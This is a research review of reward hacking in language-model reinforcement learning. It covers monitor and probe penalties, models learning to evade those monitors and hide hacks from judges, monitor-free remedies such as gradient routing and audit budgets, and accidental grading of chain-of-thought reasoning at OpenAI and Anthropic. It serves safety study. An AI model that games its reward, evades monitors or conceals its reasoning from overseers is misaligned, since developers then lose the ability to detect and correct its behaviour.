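Drift is not proof of hidden hacking either. In one run, the model never started hacking, but an unusually sensitive probe falsely flagged about 60% of its responses early on. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, and the drift had reached about −0.2. The model had learned to avoid undeserved penalties, which made the probe more accurate on the responses the model now produced.

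The judge's accuracy also fell during training, by 43% in the first three runs with a judge penalty. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same runs. Learning to evade one judge had therefore made the hacks harder for the others to detect.

Wong and colleagues looked for features of the text that correlated with the judge's mistakes. Several were more common among hacks in the monitored runs than in the unmonitored ones. One rose from 5% to 29%, but its correlation with the judge's accuracy was only −0.03. Of the four features with the strongest correlations, two changed in the direction that would make hacks harder to catch and two in the opposite direction. It is still unclear why the judge's accuracy fell, although the fall itself is well established.

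### Random errors and blind spots

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which had scored 76% and 86% on the test set. The real monitors consistently misjudged certain kinds of response, so training could reinforce those kinds, whereas random mistakes have no such pattern.

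The rewards in the coding environment show why this matters. Let $q$ be the accuracy of a monitor with random errors and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. A successful hack earns $3.5 - \lambda q$ on average, and a failed attempt that compiles earns $0.5 - \lambda(1-q)$. The failure is therefore worth more than the hack when

$$\lambda\,(2q-1) \;>\; 3$$

The next table gives the average rewards with the standard penalty of 3.0. The third column assumes the model solves 35% of the problems it attempts honestly, about the rate Wong and colleagues observed when hacking began to rise rapidly.

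| Accuracy | Hack | Honest attempt, 35% solved | Failed attempt | Penalty that makes failure better than hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.20 | above 3.75 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | −0.40 | above 7.5 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | −1.00 | none |

Wong and colleagues point out that with the 90% monitor, an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a hack. On a problem the model never solves, a hack still earns more, though a slightly larger penalty would change that. In principle, a large enough penalty can make up for random monitor errors at any accuracy above 50%.

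Raising the penalty doesn't help if the monitor always misses a certain kind of hack, because that hack gets a reward of 3.5 whether the penalty is 3 or 300. A monitor's overall test score may not predict how well it works during training. On a balanced test of ten kinds of hack, a monitor that catches nine kinds every time and always misses the tenth would score 90%, the same as one that misses each kind a tenth of the time. In the biography environment, the probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

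A developer cannot use a simulated monitor as a remedy because simulating one requires the true labels. Combining several monitors would help if they made different mistakes, but the three unused judges' losses suggest that language models make many of the same mistakes.

### How much of the reward should come from the monitor

A monitor can also fail because it has too little influence on the reward. Wong and colleagues measured this influence over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged, as the average value of

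$$\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

where the numerator is the penalty and the denominator is the reward for code that compiles and passes the tests. They varied it by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging a response, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the monitor's score.

Greater monitor influence was correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, for probes, with more drift (−0.24). Influence therefore accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in that drift. Small or rare penalties taught the model little evasion. It took up the hack despite them and showed no sign of learning to evade the monitor first.

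Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for passing the tests, 40% of runs collapsed into useless responses. In these runs, the monitor was penalizing most of the responses in a group, often wrongly. A few empty or irrelevant responses escaped the penalty and scored above the group's average. Training reinforced them, so a developer who saw only the alarm would have thought the problem was solved. Wong and colleagues count this as evading the monitor, and the average drift in runs that collapsed against a probe was −0.62.

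Screening out flagged responses instead of penalizing them prevented drift in the probe runs, but hacking continued because training still reinforced the hacks that the probe missed. When judges were the detectors, screening worked no better than a penalty.

### What improved the results

A monitor built for the specific hack worked far better. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on responses from three runs that had already learned to hack, then repeated those runs with the same seeds, using the probe as a penalty from the start. None ended in hacking, and there was no drift. On new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe. In practice, few developers could train a model to hack first and then repeat the identical run.

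More capable judges also lost less accuracy during training, although all four had similar accuracy before it. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

Easier training problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor, and delayed it by about 70 steps when it did occur. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the easier problems had only postponed hacking, and found little change. The model got more reward from solving these problems honestly, so hacking had less of an advantage.

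They then combined these lessons in the other two environments, using easier problems, more sensitive thresholds, and either a stronger judge or a screening probe. The table shows how many percentage points the hacking rate changed relative to unmonitored training.

| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | no reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | Judge | some reduction | −23.2 |
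| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | −9 |
| Biographies | Judge | no reduction | −86.2 |

Both improved designs reduced hacking in medical chat to the level of training without the loophole. The probe did so even though it was barely better than chance, catching 75% of hacks on the test set but also flagging 48% of the other responses. Screening out nearly half of the good responses lowered performance by only 1.2 points.

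In the biography task, the improved judge eliminated hacks as Wong and colleagues defined them, which were biographies with an accuracy score below 0.20 and a detail score above 0.70. But the average accuracy score was still only 0.32, compared with 0.49 for models trained without the loophole. The models were still making more false statements than honest training would have produced, in biographies that did not meet the definition of a hack. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed hacking without some loss of performance. They tested only one small model, which did not write out its reasoning.

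### Cases where penalties worked

Penalties can work well when the detector misses no hacks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checked it. A model could edit both, so it could hack by making the test accept any answer or by changing the puzzle to one it could solve. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks. After reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 96% of its responses.

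The penalty took 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 off the reward of 1 that a hack would otherwise earn. At every strength, hacking fell below 20% and the model kept improving at the real puzzles. Instructions not to tamper with the test also suppressed hacking, but the stricter version reduced the rate of correct solutions to zero.

The detector compared the test result with the true answer, so it caught every hack. The labels came from the same comparison, which matters little here because the detector is exact, though it would be a serious weakness if the detector could make mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues note that checking whether the model had altered the puzzle or the test would have worked equally well.

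Even the largest penalty left a hack with a reward of 0.25, compared with zero for a failure. If a group contains only hacks and failures, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, and standard GRPO gives every hack the same advantage as it would without the penalty, apart from a small reward for formatting. So the penalty could only have worked on puzzles that the model sometimes solved honestly. There were evidently many of these, because a model that started from the same examples with the hacks removed went on to solve about 78% of the puzzles. The same penalty would probably have had much less effect on problems beyond the model's ability.

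Khalifa and colleagues also tested the trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. The usual hack there was to write code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests, which the penalty had never covered. With stronger penalties in the original training, the share of these hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests dropped from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. A separate language model labeled the solutions, with moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators. Penalizing one kind of hack therefore made another kind less common, but the models were not training on these problems, so nothing rewarded them for finding a replacement. The 15% rate on HumanEval is still five times that of the original model.

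Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a less exact detector. They call their method Advantage Modification, but it penalizes a pattern in the activations, not an unusual advantage. They wrote pairs of sentences about situations other than programming, in which one sentence exploited a measure and the other pursued its purpose, and took the average difference between the model's activations on the two. Each response gets a score for how far its activations point in this "shortcut" direction. (They describe reading the activations at the last token of the prompt, which would give every response in a group the same score, so they presumably mean the last token of the response.)

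Let $z$ be the score in standard deviations above the group's average. In the more successful version of the method, a response with a positive $z$ has its reward multiplied by

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained models on LeetCode problems with a test function that the models could rewrite, and obtained the following hacking rates with $\alpha = 2$.

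| Model | No intervention | Judge penalty | Shortcut penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not tested | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | not tested | 16.0% |

With $\alpha = 1$, Phi-4-mini still hacked 84% of the time, probably because the penalty was too small to change which response earned more. A hack with a $z$ of 1 earns 0.94 when $\alpha$ is 1, more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt that avoids the penalty. When $\alpha$ is 2, the same hack earns −1.62.

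The labels were based on what the code did, not on the model's activations, so they were independent of the detector. They covered only one kind of hack, rewriting the tests. Wu and Tang also locked the tests to measure how well the model could solve problems honestly. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the problems after training with the penalty, compared with 1.2% after training without it and 15.2% when it had never had access to the tests.

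It is less clear whether the remaining hacks had become harder to detect. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction stayed almost the same during training, but they checked this in models trained without the penalty. Their runs lasted 200 steps, half as long as the coding runs of Wong and colleagues. The shorter runs and a different judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, may explain why the judge penalty worked so much better in Wu and Tang's experiments.

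### A monitor prepared in advance

The longest successful runs come from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They used the environment of Golechha and colleagues, in which the prompt describes three ways to cheat the tests and tells the model not to use them. In that environment, gpt-oss-20b had learned to hack despite a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had another language model write examples of using an exploit, rejecting one, and never considering one. They trained their monitor on the original model's activations as it read these examples, before it had begun to hack. On 553 responses from the version that did hack, the monitor caught all 278 hacks and raised 14 false alarms.

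They then repeated the training with the monitor in the reward. Each flagged token lost 4 points, and a heavily flagged response also lost the 4 points for passing the tests. With all three seeds, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps, twice the length of the original run, and the models solved more new problems than those trained without the monitor. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same examples did just as well, so the success does not seem to depend on the more elaborate monitor. A cruder monitor flagged so much ordinary text that the reward fell to zero, and they stopped that run after 90 steps.

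The results were much worse when the researchers left the reward alone and added the monitor's score to the loss, which let the gradient run through the monitor into the model's weights. They tried this with four monitors and three seeds each. Three of the monitors eventually failed to hold back hacking on any of their seeds, and the fourth failed on one. To test the monitors, the researchers gave each trained model the 278 known hacks to read. By step 720, none of the hacks set off the monitor's alarm for a whole response, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low. When the monitor's score had been part of the reward instead, the monitor still caught nearly all of them.

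Information about hacking remained in the activations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their main monitor still scored hacking tokens higher than other tokens almost every time, but their scores had dropped below the fixed threshold. Resetting the threshold might therefore have allowed the monitor to flag hacking again, though they did not test this during training.

The labels came from fixed rules that searched the final code for the three exploits, so they were independent of the monitor. However, the monitor had been trained on examples of the same three exploits. The rules would have counted a response that passed the tests by returning memorized answers as an honest success. Such responses did appear in a separate experiment, in which the researchers used the monitor to steer the model as it wrote.

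Every successful penalty relied on some knowledge of the hack. Khalifa and colleagues could check for it exactly, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had examples of it, and Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction because it had tracked hacking best in earlier runs. The coding monitors of Wong and colleagues failed when they were based only on general information about deception or reward hacking, and the probe worked once it was given examples of the actual hack. None of the successes shows what would happen if the model could switch to an equally rewarding hack that its developers had not thought of.

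### Reasoning that companies graded by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic have unintentionally put something like a detector into the reward. Both use language models as graders, which read a transcript and help set the reward. If the transcript includes the model's private reasoning, the grader may lower the reward when that reasoning admits to misbehaviour, even if nobody asked the grader to.

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning because it had found that doing so can hide a model's intent. A new automated system found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. OpenAI cannot rule out effects that are harder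 to measure, and would expect enough pressure of this kind to damage monitorability.

Redwood Research, which had access to an early draft, reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the measure.

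Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion and said the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Its main objection was that an effect could be too small for these tests to detect and still matter over a very long training run. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowered the score only in those. That would be about 15 trajectories per million (the review mistakenly gives a figure ten times higher), so average scores would hardly change. Yet the model might learn never to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed statements of this kind.

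OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments. All but one of these experiments graded reasoning in more samples than the training of any affected model had. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured changed little. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but noted that rare admissions might respond to pressure from grading at a different rate. Outsiders also cannot judge the total pressure, because OpenAI does not disclose how much reinforcement learning it uses.

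Anthropic exposed more of its models' reasoning to the reward function. Its risk update for Claude Mythos, cited in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, disclosed that the reward function had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. An earlier model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed.

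Redwood Research directed most of its criticism at Anthropic's processes. It estimated that a few hours of work would have revealed the error when it first occurred in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that two weeks could have produced a fairly reliable check for later models. One such check is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. The incident made Redwood significantly less confident in the Mythos model's reasoning as evidence of what the model intends. But Redwood guessed that these accidents were not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It thought it more likely that pressure on the models' visible answers had spread to their reasoning.

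A reader commenting on the Redwood post quotes a statement that the error affected only computer-use tasks, office tasks and a small set of science problems. If so, Anthropic could compare the model's reasoning on these tasks with its reasoning on unaffected tasks. This comparison would provide weaker evidence than a second training run, since the tasks differ in other ways and habits can spread between them, but it would cost much less.

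### From monitors to run statistics

KL makes both random and systematic errors. An estimate from a few hundred responses contains random sampling noise, which a policy cannot exploit. But KL is also consistently low for hacks that the reference policy was already likely to produce, and a larger penalty does not remove that blind spot. Before adding a penalty, a developer could look for such blind spots by taking hacks from an unmonitored run, sorting them by type, and calculating the log-ratio of each response to the reference policy. If the low values were concentrated in a few types, training against KL would probably favour those types.

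The strength of the penalty matters for KL too. In the coding environment, the model starts with an average reward of about 1.1. At 5 nats, a KL weight of 0.001 subtracts only 0.005, less than half of one percent of that reward. Wong and colleagues found that weak monitor penalties neither stopped hacking nor taught much evasion. If KL looks normal in a run with such a small weight, the hack probably never disturbed it. Holding the same hack to 5% of responses would take a weight of 0.74, which would subtract 3.7 at 5 nats, more than three times the average reward. Preventing the hack would therefore take far more pressure than the usual KL weights apply, and the evidence from monitors suggests that evasion and collapse become more likely as the pressure grows.

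Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw failures when they put monitors in the loss. Those failures are most relevant to statistics that depend on activations, such as energy loss, because a model can sometimes change these without changing what it writes, but it cannot lower its KL that way.

The three judges lost accuracy even though they were not used in training, which suggests that a detector kept out of the reward may also become unreliable. A developer who penalizes KL might keep entropy as an independent check, but both could look normal if the reference policy already produced the hack often and in similar words each time.

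## Acting on an alarm without changing the reward

Screening leaves every reward unchanged, but Wong and colleagues found that training still reinforced the hacks their probe missed. Screening can even create a hack. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer, a coding model that Cursor trains on the reactions of real users. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

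Newer methods use a warning sign to decide which parameters to update, which responses to check or which training recipe to run. Most were designed for warnings from monitors or exact tests, so a developer who has only KL, entropy or advantages may not be able to use them.

### Confining flagged hacks to removable parameters

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let a model learn the hacks that a monitor catches, but in a part of the network that they later delete. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, called the RETAIN and FORGET adapters. Together, the adapters increase Qwen3-8B's parameter count by about 0.7%.

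At each step, the model writes responses with both adapters switched on, and every response keeps its full reward. A response that the monitor does not flag updates both adapters, while a flagged response updates only FORGET. The model also writes a smaller batch of responses with FORGET switched off, in a separate environment that it cannot hack, and these update only RETAIN. Let $L_U$, $L_F$ and $L_A$ be the summed GRPO losses of the unflagged, flagged and hack-free responses, and $N$ the total number of responses. The gradients for the two adapters are then

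$$g_R = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_R}\big[L_U + L_A\big], \qquad g_F = \frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_F}\big[L_U + 2L_F\big]$$

The factor of 2 makes up for the RETAIN update that flagged responses do not get. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty. After training, the developer deletes FORGET.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues. The model could hack it by writing a test that accepted anything, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every test that accepted anything and missed the other hacks. Before reinforcement learning, 4.7% of responses were hacks, and 1.6% removed the rule.

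Without any intervention, most responses ended up with a test that accepted anything. A reward penalty eliminated those tests, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of its responses. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. With GRAFT, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6% once FORGET was removed. In a version where hacking was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

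Hidden tests supplied the labels, and the runs without a penalty mostly used a different hack. This experiment therefore has the independent measure and the comparison runs needed to identify learned concealment. The penalty does seem to have caused the switch between hacks, which a developer would have had trouble noticing. Ward and colleagues scored each model using only what a developer could have measured, its proxy reward minus twice its rate of visible hacks. Excluding GRAFT, the model with the best score was trained with a penalty and hacked in 28% of its responses.

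A smaller experiment shows the selection more plainly. A model with 135 million parameters answered simple questions and received a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also received 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" that it used. The monitor flagged all of them except "indeed".

| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with a penalty of 10 |
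|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | 1.1 |

Unmonitored training produced both "indeed" and "actually". With the penalty, the model used "indeed" consistently. Filtering out flagged answers doesn't solve the problem, because "indeed" still earns 0.1 more reward than the plain answer. In six toy environments like this one, the penalty and the filter both left models that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT's models did not come to prefer undetectable hacks during training, and after deletion they hacked less than models trained by any other method in the comparison.

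It is less clear why deleting FORGET also removes hacks that the monitor never flagged. In Countdown-Code, the full model already earned full reward with tests that accepted anything, so other hacks offered little benefit and never spread. But in some toy environments, the undetected hacks kept appearing and updating RETAIN. Ward and colleagues suggest that FORGET had already made these hacks likely, which left less for RETAIN to learn, though they say the evidence for this is limited. Deletion does not always remove these hacks. In a toy environment about addition, exchanging the words the monitor caught for the ones it missed left a model that hacked about 60% of the time after deletion.

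GRAFT also depends on the hack-free environment, because ordinary training doesn't test RETAIN alone. In Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues used LeetCode problems without a loophole, and training without them made no significant difference. In the toy environments, skipping hack-free training cut task performance to nearly zero in two cases and below the untrained model's in another. They had no suitable hack-free environment there, so they trained RETAIN alone on the original questions with a penalty for flagged answers. This worked but brought back some pressure to avoid the monitor, since a fifth of the responses in each step carried the penalty.

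The experiments used environments and monitors chosen because penalties fail there, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than a penalty did. RETAIN has no honest responses to learn from if the full model ends up producing only hacks.

A KL or entropy figure for a whole batch doesn't identify which responses GRAFT should route. Sending every response from a high-KL batch to FORGET would also delete what the model learned from the honest responses in that batch. A developer could instead flag individual responses with a high log-ratio to the reference policy. Unlike a penalty, this would not give the model more reward for hacks with a low log-ratio. But rare honest solutions also have high log-ratios, so the developer would delete what the model learned from them. Deletion would also still select for hacks that the flag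 misses, since a familiar hack that never set it off could survive in RETAIN.

### Using pass counts to decide what to check

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count how many responses in a GRPO group pass an easy-to-run test. They use this count, which doesn't flag any individual response, to decide where to run a limited number of more reliable tests. Hacks caught by the more reliable tests lose reward, so the method still applies a penalty, but the pass count never enters the reward.

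Because GRPO gives rarer successes larger advantages, catching a lone hack in a group prevents more reinforcement than catching one of many. Suppose the $k$ passing responses in a group of $K$ are all hacks with probability $\rho_k$ and all honest otherwise. Li and colleagues show that each check then reduces the advantage going to hacks, averaged over the group, by

$$d_k = 2\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K^3\,k}}$$

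In a group of 16 where every passing response is a hack, a check is worth 0.47 if one response passed, 0.21 if four passed and 0.03 if fifteen passed. The method therefore checks whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

A caught hack receives $2b-a$, where $a$ is the reward for passing and $b$ the reward for failing. In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught hack receives −2.5. If every pass in a group is a caught hack, this exactly reverses the advantages, and training discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have reinforced them. Giving caught hacks the failure reward would only make all the rewards in the group equal and the advantages zero.

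The experiment started from a checkpoint that hacked in 24% of its responses, with a budget to check a third of the responses that passed. When groups were checked in order of how many of their responses passed, hacking almost disappeared within about ten steps on all three seeds. When groups were checked in random order, with the same penalty and budget, 36% to 52% of responses were still hacks in the last ten steps, compared with 53% without any checks. The ordered method also needed only about half as many checks, because its budget shrank as fewer responses passed.

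The method can fail if its checking budget is too small. Checking a fifth of passing responses was enough, but when the method checked only a tenth, hacking ended at 40% and 45% on two seeds. A much heavier penalty at the smaller budget held hacking down for about 15 steps, but it then climbed back and reached 45% when the run was extended.

Hacks also persisted in responses that were not checked. When caught hacks received the same reward as failures, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes, which the checks rarely covered, rose from about half to over 80%. The same could happen to a developer who checked responses only when KL was high, since hacks in batches with normal KL would keep their full reward. It would be safer to check some responses in every batch and more when KL jumps. A false alarm would then lead to extra checks but would not penalize honest learning.

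Li and colleagues also show that advantages are informative when a developer has labels to go with them. For each planned run, they labelled responses to about 1,000 prompts and added up the advantage that hacks would receive under that run's system of checks. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether hacking would die out or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded the prediction beforehand. However, the runs lasted only 40 steps, and Li and colleagues assumed a reliable test that the model could not influence. They warn that a test with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.

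### Choosing a recipe before the run

A developer can also look for a recipe less prone to hacking before starting the expensive run. Deng and colleagues built SimHack for this purpose. It predicts the first step at which at least half of a policy's responses will be hacks. For each training problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response. It draws simulated responses from these probabilities, computes advantages much as GRPO does, and then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, since reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues estimate the size of these effects from real runs in which they labelled every response.

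SimHack, fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, was used to predict the median step at which hacking became dominant for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, while estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%. For one recipe both errors were exactly zero, probably because hacking never became dominant and such runs count as lasting to the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

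Deng and colleagues then designed new orders for the training problems and kept four that did well in simulation. In real training, hacking took 96.6% longer on average to become dominant under these orders than under four more ordinary ones, and the rate of honest solutions before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Because the comparison includes no hand-designed order that did badly in simulation, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the simulator and how much from the designs. Putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier than under many of the other orders, possibly because it left the hard problems together at the end, where honest solutions were too rare to compete with hacks.

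The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so they use less compute than running the larger model on every recipe if a developer has at least three to compare. This comparison excludes the compute needed to measure the larger model's initial behaviour, for which Deng and colleagues sampled about a million responses.

SimHack requires labels showing which responses were hacks, which KL, entropy and advantages do not provide. Errors in those labels carry over into the simulation. If a developer's detector missed some kind of hack, a recipe that encouraged it would look safe, and the developer would tend to choose it. But choosing a recipe this way does not optimize against KL or entropy, so the developer can still use them afterwards as partly independent checks. The chosen recipe may only delay hacking, so the developer still needs a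 way to tell when to stop training.

### Predicting which loophole comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which hack would spread first rather than when hacking would begin. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether its answers were correct. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern of this kind, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded responses it should produce per step at the start of training:

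$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step (256), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that use the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A pattern that the policy uses 4% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of 6.2. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy uses only 1% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so it should spread later than the first.

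The model almost never produced these patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted 14 of them in its fine-tuning data at different rates. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure spread first in all 12. The pattern the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where rewards were rarer and advantages therefore larger.

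Exposure predicts only the first hack. In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later took over. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the most exposed pattern, which had previously spread first. Another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

The calculation uses no run statistic, but it suggests that the hacks the reference policy already produces often, which raise KL least, are also likely to spread first. Lyu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so they did not test this. Their prediction also covers only patterns that someone has listed.

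### Reading samples and repairing the environment

Those two runs show the limits of fixing one loophole at a time, but a repair can still do more than a penalty. For example, making run_tests() impossible to overwrite would also stop the overwrites that no alarm had caught. A run-level statistic is enough to start a repair, because it only has to lead someone to read responses.

Part of Composer's reward, for example, depended on the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. A clarifying question is often reasonable, so the problem would be hard to see in any one response. Jackson and colleagues noticed it through monitoring, when the rate of edits fell, and changed the reward function.

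Reading responses works best when hacking is fairly common. If 5% of responses are hacks, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one, but at 1% the same chance requires a sample of about 300. Li and colleagues' results suggest that groups with few passes are a better place to look. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of their checks found a hack when they chose such groups, compared with 44% to 46% when they chose groups at random. A reader must also recognize the hack, which is difficult if it looks like a normal answer.

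Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes repairs on a much larger scale. During training of Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and adding disclaimers to gain a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, and changed the environments that had taught them. Both steps were necessary because changing the environments would not have removed habits the model already had, and unchanged environments could have taught the restored model the same habits again.

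Later that spring, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and restored them only after repair. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. In a later assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

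Repairs also select for loopholes that go undetected, because developers fix only the ones that their alarms or reviewers find. This pressure is much weaker than that of a penalty, since each repair takes people hours or days. A false alarm also does less harm than a mistaken penalty, because it wastes a reader's time, while the penalty teaches the model to avoid a good response. Developers still need an independent measure of hacking to tell whether a repair closed the loophole or only stopped the alarm.

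### Statistics that no decision uses

A developer can protect such a measure by keeping it out of every training and tuning decision. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) shows that a low reading on an ordinary monitor is not enough. Among runs that differed only in their random seed, some with the same low reading contained little hacking, while others were almost entirely hacking.

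KL, entropy and advantages take almost no compute to calculate, and developers need them to notice when training is becoming unstable. Even lowering the learning rate because KL rose is a tuning decision, so these statistics are poor candidates for a measure held out from tuning. A better one would be a set of tests that the model cannot alter, on problems not used in training or tuning. If the final model hacks in 5% of its responses, 1,000 labelled responses would usually estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

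*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?* points out that what a developer leaves out of training affects both the ability to measure alignment and the cost of retraining. If the developer waits until the end of an expensive run to use the reserved test, and it reveals hacking, they must pay for another run or release a model that failed. If they use the failure to decide what to change, they have also begun tuning against the test and need a new one for the next model.

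Some researchers already divide their measures this way. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes an automated system that tries to correct failures such as concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the system optimizes a score based on three to five benchmarks, while others are held out. This protects against tuning to particular benchmarks, but not against problems that both sets miss.

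An outside organization could make the separation stricter. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints, sampled responses, training environments and the developer's response to warning signs. They could then see how often the developer had restarted a run or changed a setting because of KL, and therefore how much selection had gone into producing a normal final value. They could also keep a test hidden from the developer, who then could not tune to it directly. But the developer would need some details of a failure to fix its cause, and each detail would make the test less independent the next time.
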